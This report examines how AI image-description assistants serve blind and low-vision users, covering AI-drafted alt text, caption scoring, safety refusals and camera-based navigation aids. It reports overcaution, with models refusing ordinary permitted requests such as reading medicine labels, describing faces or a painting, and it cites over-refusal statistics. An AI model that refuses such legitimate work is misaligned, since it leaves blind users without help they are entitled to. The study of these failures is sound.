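Describing people is harder, because a describer can see skin colour or clothes but may not know how someone identifies. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The participants wanted descriptions to say more about people's appearance than they usually do, but not to mention race, gender and disability every time. They thought the right words depended on what the describer knew about the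 person.

Someone writing about a photo of a friend may know that the friend is non-binary. A model given the same photo has to guess gender from hair and clothes or use a neutral word such as "person", which leaves out some information but avoids misgendering the friend. Participants saw benefits in AI descriptions but worried about biased ones. They belonged to groups that such systems often misidentify, so they could be both the readers of a bad description and the people it misdescribes.

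Context also helps in deciding whether to mention race. In the study by Stangl and colleagues, one participant wanted descriptions of news pictures to mention race to help hold the media to account for racial profiling. Mentioning race only for people who are not white would have the opposite effect, so a publisher needs one policy for all its pictures.

### Drafting with AI, deciding by hand

Alex Katsarakes of the American Foundation for the Blind recommends that people keep control of alt text and use AI to assist them. Software can find pictures without descriptions and suggest wording. A person who knows the page then decides whether the picture needs a description, removes anything false or irrelevant, and adds information unavailable to the model. Katsarakes also wants platforms to label AI-written text, let readers report mistakes or ask for more detail, and test the results with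 blind and low-vision people.

The person should first tell the model where the picture will appear and why. For the raincoat, "product photo for an online shop" would remove most of the protest details from the draft. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier study of a browser extension that automatically gave GPT-4V the text of the surrounding web page. Blind and low-vision participants found the resulting descriptions more relevant and better than those written from the image alone.

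The human reviewer should look at the picture before reading the draft. A fluent description can lead a reviewer to check only what it mentions and miss what it leaves out.

One study supports having people write alt text with AI. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) compared alt text people wrote with AI to alt text people wrote alone, using figures from human-computer interaction research. Experts in that field rated the text written with AI higher on all five questions, and the human-only text fell short of their expectations.

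The questions covered accuracy, completeness and clarity, but not whether the text was too long. This omission may have favoured AI-assisted text if it was more detailed. Experts can judge whether a description of a graph is correct, but a blind student has to listen to it, and might prefer one sentence about the trend with the details available on request.

### Why a high caption score can mislead

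Automatic scoring rewards wording close to a reference caption, so a wrong description can score well. If a sighted person wrote the caption, the scoring can also mark down a description that would suit a blind reader.

A very simple score shows both problems. Suppose a sighted person captioned the protest photo "a woman in a yellow coat holds a sign in a street", and the score is the share of words in a new description that also appear in that caption:

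| New description | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a woman in a red coat holds a sign in a street | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| yellow hooded raincoat with a zip front and two flap pockets | 2 of 11 | 18% |

The first description gets the colour wrong, so a shopper who relied on it would order the wrong coat. The second is correct and much more useful on the shop's page, but it scores far lower. Real scoring programs are more sophisticated, and some would match "raincoat" with "coat". They still can't raise the score for mentioning the pockets if whoever wrote the reference caption had no reason to include them.

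Some programs avoid reference captions by measuring how well a description fits the image. But both descriptions in the earlier table fit the protest photo, so a program given only the photo can't identify which one belongs in the shop.

Research reviewed in *CANVAS* (2026) found that automatic scores matched blind and low-vision people's preferences only weekly, and that scores computed without reference captions did not account for context that mattered for accessibility. The paper recommends judging descriptions by whether they contain what blind and low-vision users ask for. On the shop's page, a tester could count how many of three details the alt text gives: the coat's colour, how it fastens and whether it has pockets.

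## Do refusals and safety filters cost blind users more?

A refusal is usually worse for a blind person than for a sighted one, because the sighted person can look at the photo, label or screen instead. There is much less evidence that assistants refuse blind people more often. Most of the evidence on refusals comes from users' own accounts, and the few controlled tests varied something other than the user's blindness.

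### The same rule at a different price

In September 2023, a blind hotel guest asked Be My AI how to warm a freezing room. The guest wrote on AppleVis that the app refused to explain, citing a safety constraint. A volunteer then found that the thermostat had raised, arrow-shaped buttons, which the guest had missed by touch and the app had not mentioned. A sighted guest who got the same refusal could have seen the buttons and turned up the heat without help.

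The yearly cost of refusals to one user is roughly

requests × share refused × cost of each refusal.

A rough estimate made earlier from the American Foundation for the Blind's survey is that BLV users ask for about 207 descriptions a year and sighted users about 56. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant refuses 2% of everyone's requests, and that after each refusal a blind user spends 15 minutes finding someone to help while a sighted user spends ten seconds looking. The blind user then loses about an hour a year and the sighted user about 11 seconds, although the assistant applied the same rule to both.

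The share of requests refused can also differ between blind users and others. An assistant might refuse more often when a user mentions being blind. Or its rules might be the same for everyone but restrict things that blind people ask about more, such as faces and medicine labels. British law calls the first direct discrimination and the second indirect discrimination. A company can fix the first by making the model respond the same way whether or not a user mentions being blind, but fixing the second requires narrowing the rule or adding an exception.

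Blind users also need to know why a model refused, because the reason determines whether another photo could help. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) sorts the replies in which a model withholds an answer into those that cite a lack of visual evidence, those that cite safety, and those that give no clear reason. A new photo may supply missing evidence, but another photo of the same thing won't change a refusal based on policy. A blind user who is told only "I can't help with that" has to guess which problem it is, whereas a sighted user can see whether the picture was blurred.

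Refusals seem less common than errors in ordinary use. In the diary study, GPT-4o left 10.8% of the answerable questions unanswered, so policy refusals were at most about half as common as replies that were at least partly wrong.

### The 2023 dispute over faces

Be My AI's treatment of photos changed several times in twelve days. On 7 September 2023, an AppleVis user reported that the app had declined to describe a photo of a dog, citing community guidelines, but had described a second, practically identical photo. The next day, users noticed that it had started describing faces.

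By 11 September the app was rejecting many photos. Users got a reply that the image was only a placeholder with a message that the original "may contain sensitive content". One user got this reply for a birthday card from a grandmother and for a portrait of a nephew holding a dog. The app had earlier described the portrait in detail, including the nephew's smile. The wording of the reply suggests that a safety filter had replaced the pictures before the model received them, so the model could describe only the placeholder.

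Redmond ran into the problem at Vision Ireland, where a colleague could not get a description of a photo in her library. Two others tried and also failed. They concluded that the app had gone from blurring faces to blocking every image with a face in it, which made it useless in many situations. Arguments in Facebook groups became heated, and some people blamed Be My Eyes. Redmond understood the anger but thought some of it had become irrational.

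On 18 September, Be My Eyes attributed the missing descriptions to OpenAI's engine and to "legitimate privacy considerations". It said both companies had to follow emerging and differing national and international laws. It warned that the app might refuse some images altogether while they looked for a solution, and might not be able to describe faces fully in the short term.

Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy the next morning, and shortly afterwards Redmond found that the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked the chief executive about the change, the executive confirmed only that the feature was currently working. Redmond did not learn whether the new policy had restored it.

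A week later, OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe people's faces and features without naming them, a compromise it called a more equitable experience for blind users. It hoped one day to let blind users identify people "just like sighted people do", if it could address concerns about privacy and bias. It also asked, without answering, whether visually impaired people should get special consideration when companies decide what a model may infer about people.

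The user's safety was a concern as well as the privacy of the people pictured, because a model can misidentify someone. A blind user who is told that their neighbour is at the door may open it to a stranger, a mistake that a sighted person would notice at once.

Separating description from identification addresses much of this, but descriptions can also cause problems. Redmond once heard that someone's hair was messy, which is partly an opinion but could be useful to a blind person checking their own hair before an interview.

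### What OpenAI trained the model to refuse

OpenAI trained the 2023 model to refuse three kinds of question about people in images: who they are, sensitive traits such as their age or race, and conclusions the image cannot support, such as their personality type. It reported these results:

| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Identify a person | more than 98% |
| Draw an unsupported conclusion about a person | 100% |
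| Give advice on illegal activity | 97.2% |

OpenAI wanted the model to refuse every request in these tests. A model that refused to discuss any photo of a person would have scored perfectly on the first two, so the figures don't show whether blind users could get ordinary descriptions. OpenAI called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

The rule on sensitive traits is also hard to reconcile with describing people. After Be My AI began describing faces again, it described a photo of Redmond as showing "a young man" by a lake, which gives both an age group and a gender. A strict ban on estimating age would remove "young", but a sighted person sees both traits immediately, and a description without them would sound odd.

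OpenAI also measured refusal style and counted only concise refusals as correct. Training raised the share of concise refusals from 7.5% to 50% for unsupported conclusions, and from 44.4% to 72.2% for illegal activity. But users generally prefer refusals that give a reason and offer an alternative, according to research reviewed in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). If a blind user asks who is in a photo, for example, an assistant could reply that it does not name people, but that the photo shows a woman with short grey hair and a red scarf. That description may be enough for the user to recognise an aunt.

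Later models vary enormously in how often they decline to describe people. *VISTA* (2026) compares six models on images of people from five ethnic groups:

| Model | Lowest refusal rate for any group | Highest refusal rate for any group |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.4% (Black) | 50.8% (Asian) |
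| Phi-3.5-Vision | 49.1% (Middle Eastern) | 64.7% (Asian) |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, would rarely refuse a blind person going through family photos, but Phi-3.5-Vision would refuse about half the time. With either of the last two models, someone with an Asian family would get the fewest descriptions. Qwen2-VL mostly replied that people should not be judged on their appearance. That is a fair answer to a question about someone's character, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know what their niece looks like.

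### Adult images

One AppleVis user asked Be My AI for more detail about a photo of his or her wife in a bikini. The app declined, to protect the wife's privacy. She was listening, and she laughed and asked why she would have posed on a beach if she had wanted privacy. The app had no way to confirm that she agreed, but a sighted spouse could have looked at the photo without asking for a description.

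Several users on the forum wanted a switch that would let adults allow explicit descriptions. Others opposed the idea or didn't want to push for it. One thought explicit material had no place in an app that children also used, and another feared that a single news story about a child using the app on a sibling's magazine could lead to restrictions on the whole technology. Sighted people object to these refusals too. Hanuschock and Silverman quote a sighted survey respondent with a physical disability who accepted parental controls but wanted descriptions of virtually any photo.

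Be My Eyes appears to have moved towards the users who wanted more described, since the system prompt that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues published allows descriptions of adult content. The prompt has no rule about faces or names, so any limits on describing them must come from elsewhere, such as the model's training.

A separate safety filter can still block the image or the reply, and its rules may conflict with the prompt's. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the chip company Nvidia for training such filters. One of its rules forbids "vivid or explicit descriptions" of images that are not suitable for all audiences, including images of graphic violence, but allows general information and warnings.

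Ghosh and colleagues wrote this rule to screen requests to image generators, which make pictures from vivid descriptions. It would cause a problem for blind readers, who often need vivid descriptions, only if a developer reused it in an app that describes images. The app could then warn that a news photo of a bombed street was graphic, but it could not describe what the photo showed.

These judgements also depend on who makes them, since the people labelling conversations for the same dataset agreed with each other only about 74% of the time. They could mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution", and a developer can then choose whether the filter treats those cases as safe or unsafe. Developers of an app for blind adults could reasonably choose differently from developers of a homework app.

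Some refusals seem to come from a single word. In *Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 refused to describe a painting of Saint Francis in ecstasy, which the paper attributes to "ecstasy" also being the name of a drug. A sighted museum visitor who got this reply would still have the painting. (Filters might also mistake typed braille for a coded message, but this remains only a hypothesis for the blank replies in BrailleBench (Clemson).)

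### The refused medicine label

Lamb and Yosef's complaint about medicine labels comes from a call with blind technologists and leaders of the American Council of the Blind. One participant's husband had prescriptions that did not come in an accessible form, and the bottles were piling up. She wanted an AI to read the labels, but safety guardrails stopped her.

The story is second-hand, and Lamb and Yosef don't name the product or quote her request. She may have asked what a label said or how much her husband should take. Nothing in the account suggests that the assistant would have answered a sighted person, so it is an example of a rule that burdens blind people more, not one that a company applies to them more often.

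OpenAI concluded that its 2023 model was not fit for any medical function. Testers with medical training found that it could interpret a medical image correctly once and wrongly the next time. It also missed characters and sometimes merged two nearby pieces of text into a term that did not exist. On a medicine bottle, the name, strength and dose are all close together. GPT-4o, a later model, still misread some doses in the diary study.

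Reading a label is different from giving medical advice. Judging whether two drugs are safe together takes medical knowledge, which the model may get wrong, but a blind user who asks what a label says only needs the pharmacist's words, which a sighted person can read without asking anyone. A company can stop its assistant from recommending a dose and still let it read out the one printed on the bottle.

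Be My AI's prompt has a rule on transcribing text that makes no exception for medicines. Be My Eyes warns users about prescriptions, but someone can still use the app to find the right bottle among six and then confirm the dose with a pharmacist. If the app refused to read medicine labels, it couldn't help them find the right bottle.

Warnings protect people less once they stop listening to them, so the case for refusing is strongest for drugs where one misread digit could be fatal.

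### Who sees the image instead

After a refusal, a blind person often has to show the document to someone else. Many would rather not. Hanuschock and Silverman asked people who used AI descriptions whether they would prefer AI or a human reader for sensitive material:

| What happens to the images | Disabled users who preferred AI | Nondisabled users who preferred AI |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not save or share them | 60% | 60% |
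| The tool shares them with a technology company | 17% | 28% |

These answers contradict the common assumption, noted by Hanuschock and Silverman, that disabled people will give up privacy to get access. The sample included 458 disabled and 164 nondisabled users, so an 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 17% is about 78 of all the disabled users, 168 of whom were sighted. Even if all 78 were blind or had low vision, they would make up only 27% of the 290 blind and low-vision users, so that group was no keener than nondisabled people to send private images to a company.

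These preferences complicate the argument against refusals. If an assistant refuses to read a bank statement, a blind person may have to show it to a neighbour, but reading it on a company's servers also reduces the person's privacy. A filter on those servers does little to protect the user, because the image has already left the phone by the time the filter blocks it. A model that runs entirely on the phone could read the statement without exposing it to anyone.

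Companies that filter images must also decide what to do with the ones they object to. One AppleVis user asked whether a company should report someone who sends in a photo of illegal drugs. A member of the site's editorial team thought it should not, because AI misidentifies things and a mistaken report could have severe consequences. Blind users have an extra reason to worry, since they may not know what is in a photo until the app describes it.

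### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal, and most studies of it use only text. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) gave 21 open models harmless requests that sounded risky. Refusal rates ranged from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.70% for Airavata, an Indian model. Models refuse less often when requests do not sound risky. Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of the risky-sounding requests but 2.80% of a set of ordinary prompts about people and groups.

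The evidence conflicts on whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. If they do, blind users who ask for fewer of these refusals may also be asking for a less safe assistant. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it went along with harmful ones. But *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of 32 models in which safety correlated strongly with refusing harmless requests (0.89).

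The choice of models may explain part of the conflict. Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model but still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, and including a few models like that can hide a trade-off among better ones. However, Qwen 2.5 7B was both helpful and safe on this test, refusing only 0.80% of the harmless requests and complying with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

Results from text may not apply to blind users, who so often send a photo. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, sent 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding requests to 17 open models, with and without a plain white image. They tested five of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. None of the requests mentioned an image, so the white rectangle should have made no difference. These are some of the results:

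| Model | Harmless requests refused, text only | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% |

Ordinary photographs usually had much the same effect as the blank image. A company that checks for over-refusal using text alone could therefore miss a problem that affects people who attach photos. Depending on the model, those people might get more or fewer refusals than other users. The test does not show what happens when the request is about the photo itself, as it usually is for a blind user.

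Newer and larger models still refuse requests when there could be reasons to grant them. Pattison and colleagues (who use "blind" only as a metaphor) tested models from early 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The models refused 75.4% of the researchers' requests for help getting round rules that a reasonable person would consider unjust, absurd or badly applied. They often discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined.

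This matters for Lamb and Yosef's proposal that assistants treat an accessibility need as a reason to answer, because a model may acknowledge that a user cannot see a label and still refuse to read it. But the requests in this test involved breaking a rule, unlike reading a label, so the 75.4% figure does not show how often these models would refuse to help a blind person.

### Whether mentioning a disability changes refusals

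The most direct test would compare refusals with and without a statement that the user is blind. Upadhyay and colleagues varied what users disclosed but measured how much content the answers lost, not refusals. Two other studies measured refusals but did not vary the user's disability.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open models to adopt one of 15 identities and then gave them harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. The reported average refusal rates ranged from 4.24% for models in the role of an able-bodied person to 14.67% for those in the role of a Black person. The rate for a physically disabled person was between 5.62% and 8.28%, because it was in neither the top five nor the bottom five.

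Assigning a disabled identity may therefore have raised refusals slightly, but the choice of model mattered far more. When rating offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and the much newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10%. Google's Gemma 2 models, however, refused more than the original Gemma models. A model might also refuse because of the role-play itself, since playing a disabled person is an odd task.

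Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, varied the disability of the person in the picture. They asked 15 models to describe the people in 200 artificial images, then repeated the request with a note that the person might have a certain type of disability. The average change in refusals depended heavily on the type:

| Disability mentioned | Change in refusals (percentage points) |
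|---|---|
| Genetic or developmental | +22.8 |
| Mental health | +19.0 |
| Learning | +15.9 |
| Neurological | +15.8 |
| Sensory processing or cognitive | +4.6 |
| Speech | +3.4 |
| Mobility | +2.8 |
| Hearing | −0.7 |
| Vision | −1.9 |

The result for vision is mildly reassuring for a blind person who takes a selfie to check their appearance, because they are both the user and the person in the picture. A blind parent might have more trouble with a photo of a child if they mention that the child has Down's syndrome, though much would depend on the assistant. Averaged over all nine types of disability, refusals rose by 41.7 points with GPT-4o but by only 0.2 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

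GPT-4o's refusals did prevent some bad descriptions. Given a note that someone may have depression, many models read sadness into the picture. Compared with their neutral descriptions, Claude Haiku 4.5 added unsupported interpretations in 39% of cases and Gemma 3 4B in 94%, while GPT-4o did so in under 3%.

Haiku could avoid most such guesses without refusing more often. When Panda and colleagues added an instruction to be factual and neutral and to avoid assumptions, its unsupported interpretations fell from 39% to 4%. Mentioning a disability in the prompt had raised Mistral Small 3.1's refusal rate by 34.8 percentage points, but with the added instruction, the rate returned to about what it was without the mention. GPT-4o still refused about 41 points more often when the prompt mentioned a disability.

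## Can assistants guide a blind person who is moving?

An AI assistant can describe a room as the camera moves around it and help a blind person find things, but it is not yet a safe way to avoid obstacles while walking. Google tells people not to use Guided Vision for that. The glasses that did well in trials with blind walkers had distance sensors, and everyone in the most detailed trial also carried a cane.

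### What a walker needs to hear

When a blind person is moving, an assistant's answer goes out of date as they wait for it, so a delay matters more than it does when reading a label. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person travels 4.2 metres during a three-second delay.

Suppose a blind user is walking forward and the camera captures a litter bin five metres ahead and one metre to the right. In clock-face directions, where twelve o'clock is straight ahead, the bin is just past twelve. Three seconds later, the user hears that it is five metres away at twelve o'clock. By then it is 80 centimetres ahead and still a metre to the right, which is nearly two o'clock. The answer was correct when the camera took the picture, but a user who steps to the right to avoid the bin could walk into it.

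Some navigation aids are much faster than this. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 108 studies of such aids and related technology. In one, Silva and Wimalaratne sent pictures to an online service and got object names back in 570 to 650 milliseconds. In another, Gao and colleagues built glasses that responded in under 320 milliseconds. The last column below uses a slower walking pace, the average for a group of blind students walking outdoors with canes.

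| Delay | Distance covered at 1.4 m/s | Distance covered at 0.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 seconds | 0.4 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.57 to 0.65 seconds | 0.8 to 0.9 m | 0.4 to 0.5 m |
| 3 seconds | 4.2 m | 2.1 m |

Speech adds to the delay, since even "bin, two metres, one o'clock" takes a couple of seconds to say. Tones and vibrations are quicker, but they carry less information.

Directions also have to be relative to the walker's body. If a phone points 30 degrees to the right of the way its owner is walking, an object in the middle of the picture is at one o'clock, not twelve. Camera glasses have a similar problem whenever the wearer turns their head.

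Distance is hard to judge from a single picture, because a small object nearby can look the same size as a large one further off. A common method is to assume how tall the object really is:

distance = assumed height × focal length ÷ height in the picture,

with the last two measured in pixels. If the software assumes that a bollard is 1 metre tall and it is really 0.7 metres, a bollard 3.5 metres away seems to be 5 metres away. A laser or depth sensor avoids this by measuring the distance directly.

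A guide also has to stay quiet most of the time. Blind people listen for traffic and echoes as they walk, and a running commentary can drown out those sounds. Vibration leaves the ears free, but Silva and Wimalaratne's testers got confused in crowded places when several motors on a belt vibrated at once. Some designers cut the number of messages, for example by announcing "three persons" once instead of each person separately.

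An assistant's silence can also be dangerous, because it can mean either that the way is clear or that the system has missed an obstacle. A blind walker may not discover a missed obstacle until they reach it.

### Directions from still pictures

In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) examined how well models give directions. From two collections of pavement scenes, they chose 1,152 pictures that sighted people could make out easily. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the requests for directions, such as how to enter a particular shop. Twenty-four sighted people then removed unrealistic requests and added others. After the researchers' own checks, 4,979 requests remained.

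Small open models, including LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL, generated the answers, and GPT-4o mini polished them. A typical answer was to turn towards ten o'clock and walk three to five steps. These models are much older than the ones in today's assistants, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a current assistant would be.

A small group of blind and low-vision people (six according to the main text, eight according to the appendix) rated some of the answers. They wanted a short overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps. They did not find general warnings to watch out for cars very useful.

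Twenty-five sighted people then scored about 2,100 answers against the pictures. They judged most answers entirely safe and possible to act on, but the models often failed to give precise directions and distances. Nearly 1,000 answers contained hallucinations, under a broad definition that included repeated text and steps in the wrong order.

The blind and low-vision participants found that the answers reduced their fear, but this is limited reassurance. They rated the descriptions in interviews or online without walking the routes, so they could not have discovered any wrong turns.

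The requests also reflect sighted people's ideas of what blind people do. The instructions to GPT-4o mini ruled out requests based on colour or sound, along with verbs such as "locate" and "feel". But many people with low vision see colours, and finding things is one of the main reasons to use a live camera. The instructions gave looking in a mirror as an example of a useless request, although blind people ask assistants to check their appearance. The BLV participants checked the quality of the requests, but they could not judge the ones the instructions excluded.

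Kim and colleagues used the scores to build an automatic judge for other models' directions. It would be an easy way to compare two versions of an assistant, but it predicts what sighted people would think of directions for a still picture, not whether a blind person could follow them. The researchers suggest extending it to continuous video and to differences between cane users and guide dog users.

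Research on navigation aids often leaves out blind people. Only five of the 22 complete systems that Zandi and colleagues compared had reported tests with people confirmed to be blind or have low vision. Even in those five, 21 of the 82 participants were sighted people in blindfolds, who hadn't had time to learn the skills blind people use every day.

### Reaching for a bottle

Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses*, tested a simpler task than walking down a street. The user names an object, such as a red bottle, and looks around. When the software finds the object, tones in the left and right ears guide the user towards it, and other changes in the sound show whether it is higher or lower.

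Five blindfolded people used these glasses and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to reach objects among distractors. They averaged 53 seconds with the tones and 126 seconds with Meta's built-in AI, which described the scene. According to Zandi and colleagues, Meta AI once sent a participant to the wrong side of the room, where they searched for about four minutes.

Zandi and colleagues present this as a comparison between a local system and an online one, and suggest that each suits different needs. But the two pairs of glasses also differed in how they gave directions. The tones let users correct their aim continuously, whereas with Meta AI they had to ask, listen and move before asking again. A shorter delay would not have stopped Meta AI from naming the wrong side of the room. The result is better evidence for continuous directional sound than for running the model locally. Singh and colleagues'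 system can also send its video to a phone or computer for processing.

Blind people might get different times, since they have more practice at searching by touch and sound. The glasses helped one blind user shop for groceries, but that was a demonstration with no comparison to other methods.

### What Guided Vision is for

Google's Guided Vision is closer to this kind of search than to a walking guide. Kay (2026) announced it in *September Android Drop* a month before its release and gave examples of its use: reading the small print on food, ordering from a menu in a dim restaurant and identifying household objects. Users can start it from the TalkBack menu. Keverenge notes that an earlier Gemini Live feature highlighted objects on the screen, which doesn't help someone who can't see it.

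The visual interpreting company Aira helped Google train the feature with tens of thousands of hours of interpreting, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). Google also tested it with blind and low-vision people in several countries, including India, Brazil and Indonesia.

Kay's announcement warns in a footnote against using Guided Vision for navigation and says the feature is not a mobility aid. The announcement gives no figures for delay or accuracy, so users can't work out how far they would walk before hearing about an obstacle.

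Describing a scene is hard to separate from guiding the user in practice. In a launch post quoted by Digital Matters, Google suggests using Guided Vision to get an overview of an unfamiliar room. A person who hears that the door is on the far left will probably walk towards it. Even the camera instructions include stepping back, which moves the user into space the camera isn't showing. That is harmless in most kitchens but could be disastrous on a railway platform.

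Aira set a different limit for its own AI interpreter. Braille Monitor (2025) reports that early uses included finding the way around airports and hotels, but Aira's Mr Otillio said the service excluded outdoor navigation because of safety concerns and the AI's technical limits. Professionals supervised testers of Google DeepMind's related prototype in real time, so good results from those tests would not show how safe the system is without supervision.

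### Trials with blind walkers

Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, studied 29 blind students aged 10 to 20 at two schools in India. Each student walked a 100-metre indoor route and a 410-metre outdoor route, once with a cane alone and once with a cane and smart glasses. The glasses have a camera and a laser sensor, and announce obstacles and their distance through an earpiece. They are a dedicated navigation aid, not a general assistant like Gemini. The students first trained with the glasses for 30 to 90 minutes.

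| Average per walk | Indoors: cane | Indoors: cane and glasses | Outdoors: cane | Outdoors: cane and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Pauses of more than 5 seconds | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Requests for help | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Time in seconds | 229 | 255 | 578 | 626 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Collisions fell by more than half on both routes. The students also walked more slowly with the glasses, by 11% indoors and 8% outdoors, which may account for part of the drop.

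Another measure in the same study seems to favour the cane. It was based only on whether a student hit any obstacle, and outdoors it rose from 0.1 with the cane to 0.6 with the glasses. But if only one student in ten had hit anything with the cane alone, those few would have needed about 16 collisions each to produce the overall average of 1.6, and the results don't vary enough for that. The researchers may have recorded a 1 for a walk without a collision, in which case this measure also favours the glasses.

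Other problems are harder to dismiss. The paper calls the trial a crossover, in which the order of the two conditions would normally vary, but also says that students used the cane alone first. If they all did, they knew the route better by the time they wore the glasses. The definition of a collision also appears to include contact by the cane, although a cane works by touching obstacles. The drop in collisions could therefore partly reflect fewer cane contacts rather than fewer bodily ones. One of the researchers works for Smart Health Technologies in Bengaluru, which may be the same company as SHG Technologies, the Bengaluru firm that makes the glasses.

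Two devices in Zandi and colleagues' review also had trials with blind people. Twelve blind and visually impaired volunteers used Gao and colleagues' glasses over seven months, the longest trial among the 22 systems. The reported collision avoidance rate was 100%, but Zandi and colleagues are suspicious of this figure because it came from controlled conditions. Silva and Wimalaratne tested their belt with two blind people, three people with low vision and five blindfolded people. It detected 98% of obstacles in front of the wearer but only 67% of drop-offs, such as a step down.

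A system called LLM-Glasses comes closer to using a chat assistant as a walking guide. It combines object-detection software with GPT-4o and gives directions by touch at the wearer's temples. In controlled trials, 91.8% of its decisions were correct when there were no obstacles, but only 81.5% when obstacles were moving, an error rate far too high for a busy pavement.

### Adding to a cane or replacing it

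Drop-offs are the strongest reason to use these tools only as a supplement to a cane or guide dog. A person who relied on Silva and Wimalaratne's belt would get no warning of about one in three drop-offs. A cane finds a kerb or a step by touch, without a processing delay or a battery. A guide dog can lead its owner around moving obstacles and stop at crossings.

But canes and dogs have limits that technology could overcome. A cane misses low-hanging signs and branches at head height, and neither a cane nor a dog can read a sign or name a building. Guide dogs are also scarce and expensive. One American school estimates that it pays about $60,000 to breed, raise and train each dog.

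Blind people's reports of greater independence mostly fit this division of labour. For example, the woman in the University of Maryland study who found an exit door with Be My AI and her cane got information from the app that the cane could not give, but she did not depend on the app to avoid bumping into things.

The Indian trial offers some support for these reports. The students felt more confident with the glasses and found the routes easier, but they asked for help only slightly less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence can be a risk if it grows faster than the device's accuracy. The students carried a cane on every walk, so the trial tested the glasses only as a supplement to the cane.

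The study also did not test the situations where a blind person might most want help, such as crossing a road, walking through a crowd or going out at night. An observer stayed close by on the outdoor route. A better measure of independence would be how often people go somewhere new alone after several months with the device, and whether they get hurt on the way.

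## How to test for equal service

The Indian trial of smart glasses compared the same students on the same routes, with and without the device. Few tests of AI assistants make paired comparisons like this. For example, the photo test by Garg and colleagues had no sighted photographers, and the studies of refusals did not vary whether the user was blind.

Each meaning of equal service needs its own paired test, with only one thing changed:

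| Meaning of equal service | What changes | What stays the same | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply to the same request | Whether the user mentions being blind | Photo, question and model | Refusals and missing facts |
| Same help with the same need | Who takes the photo, or whether the text is in print or braille | Object or task, and the correct answer | Replies that give the information wanted |
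| Same risk of harm | Who receives the answer | The answer, including planted errors | Errors that people act on |

### With and without a mention of blindness

The first test is easy to set up because a researcher only has to add a sentence about the user's vision to a request. But if the researcher collects only one reply per condition, as Upadhyay and colleagues did, ordinary variation between replies can look like an effect of the disclosure. Collecting five replies to each version would separate the two.

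Any extra sentence might change a reply, so the test also needs a comparison sentence unrelated to vision, such as "I am left-handed and use a trackball." In the same study, 16 of the 26 disclosures came in an earlier message, such as a question about setting up the screen reader JAWS. These changed the answers more than one-line statements did. But the version without a disclosure had no earlier message, so part of the effect may come from having just discussed software. A fairer comparison would start that version with a question about printer settings.

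Test prompts should also be worded like what blind people type. Taheri and colleagues interviewed a blind person who used to explain that they needed the garlic salt pointed out "because I'm blind", but who finds this much less necessary with newer assistants. People tend to mention that they are blind when a task calls for it, so a realistic test would include requests like the one about garlic salt, as well as physics questions that begin with an unrelated statement about sight.

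Researchers also have to decide in advance which requests a model should answer. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) asked eight open models to guess the gender, income and other traits of a question's writer. When no disability was mentioned, the models guessed 58.6% of the time on average. Mentioning a disability changed that rate by no more than about 4% for most models, but Llama 3.3 guessed 12% more often. Most tests of refusals treat answering more often as more helpful. In this test, the question gave no real evidence about its writer, so declining was correct, and Llama 3.3 did worse when a disability was mentioned.

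### The same object and two photographers

To compare photos fairly, researchers could have blind and sighted people photograph the same 20 products with the same model of phone and ask the same question about each one. This would rule out the possibility that the products in the blurred photos were harder to name.

Participants should take as many photos as they normally would. The answer to the first photo shows how well the model handles the pictures people send. The final answer and the time taken to get it measure the whole service, including any help with aiming the camera. If both groups get the right cooking time, but blind users take three minutes to get it and sighted users take ten seconds, the service is equally accurate but not equally helpful. The products photographed should include some that mainly blind people own, such as a braille note-taker.

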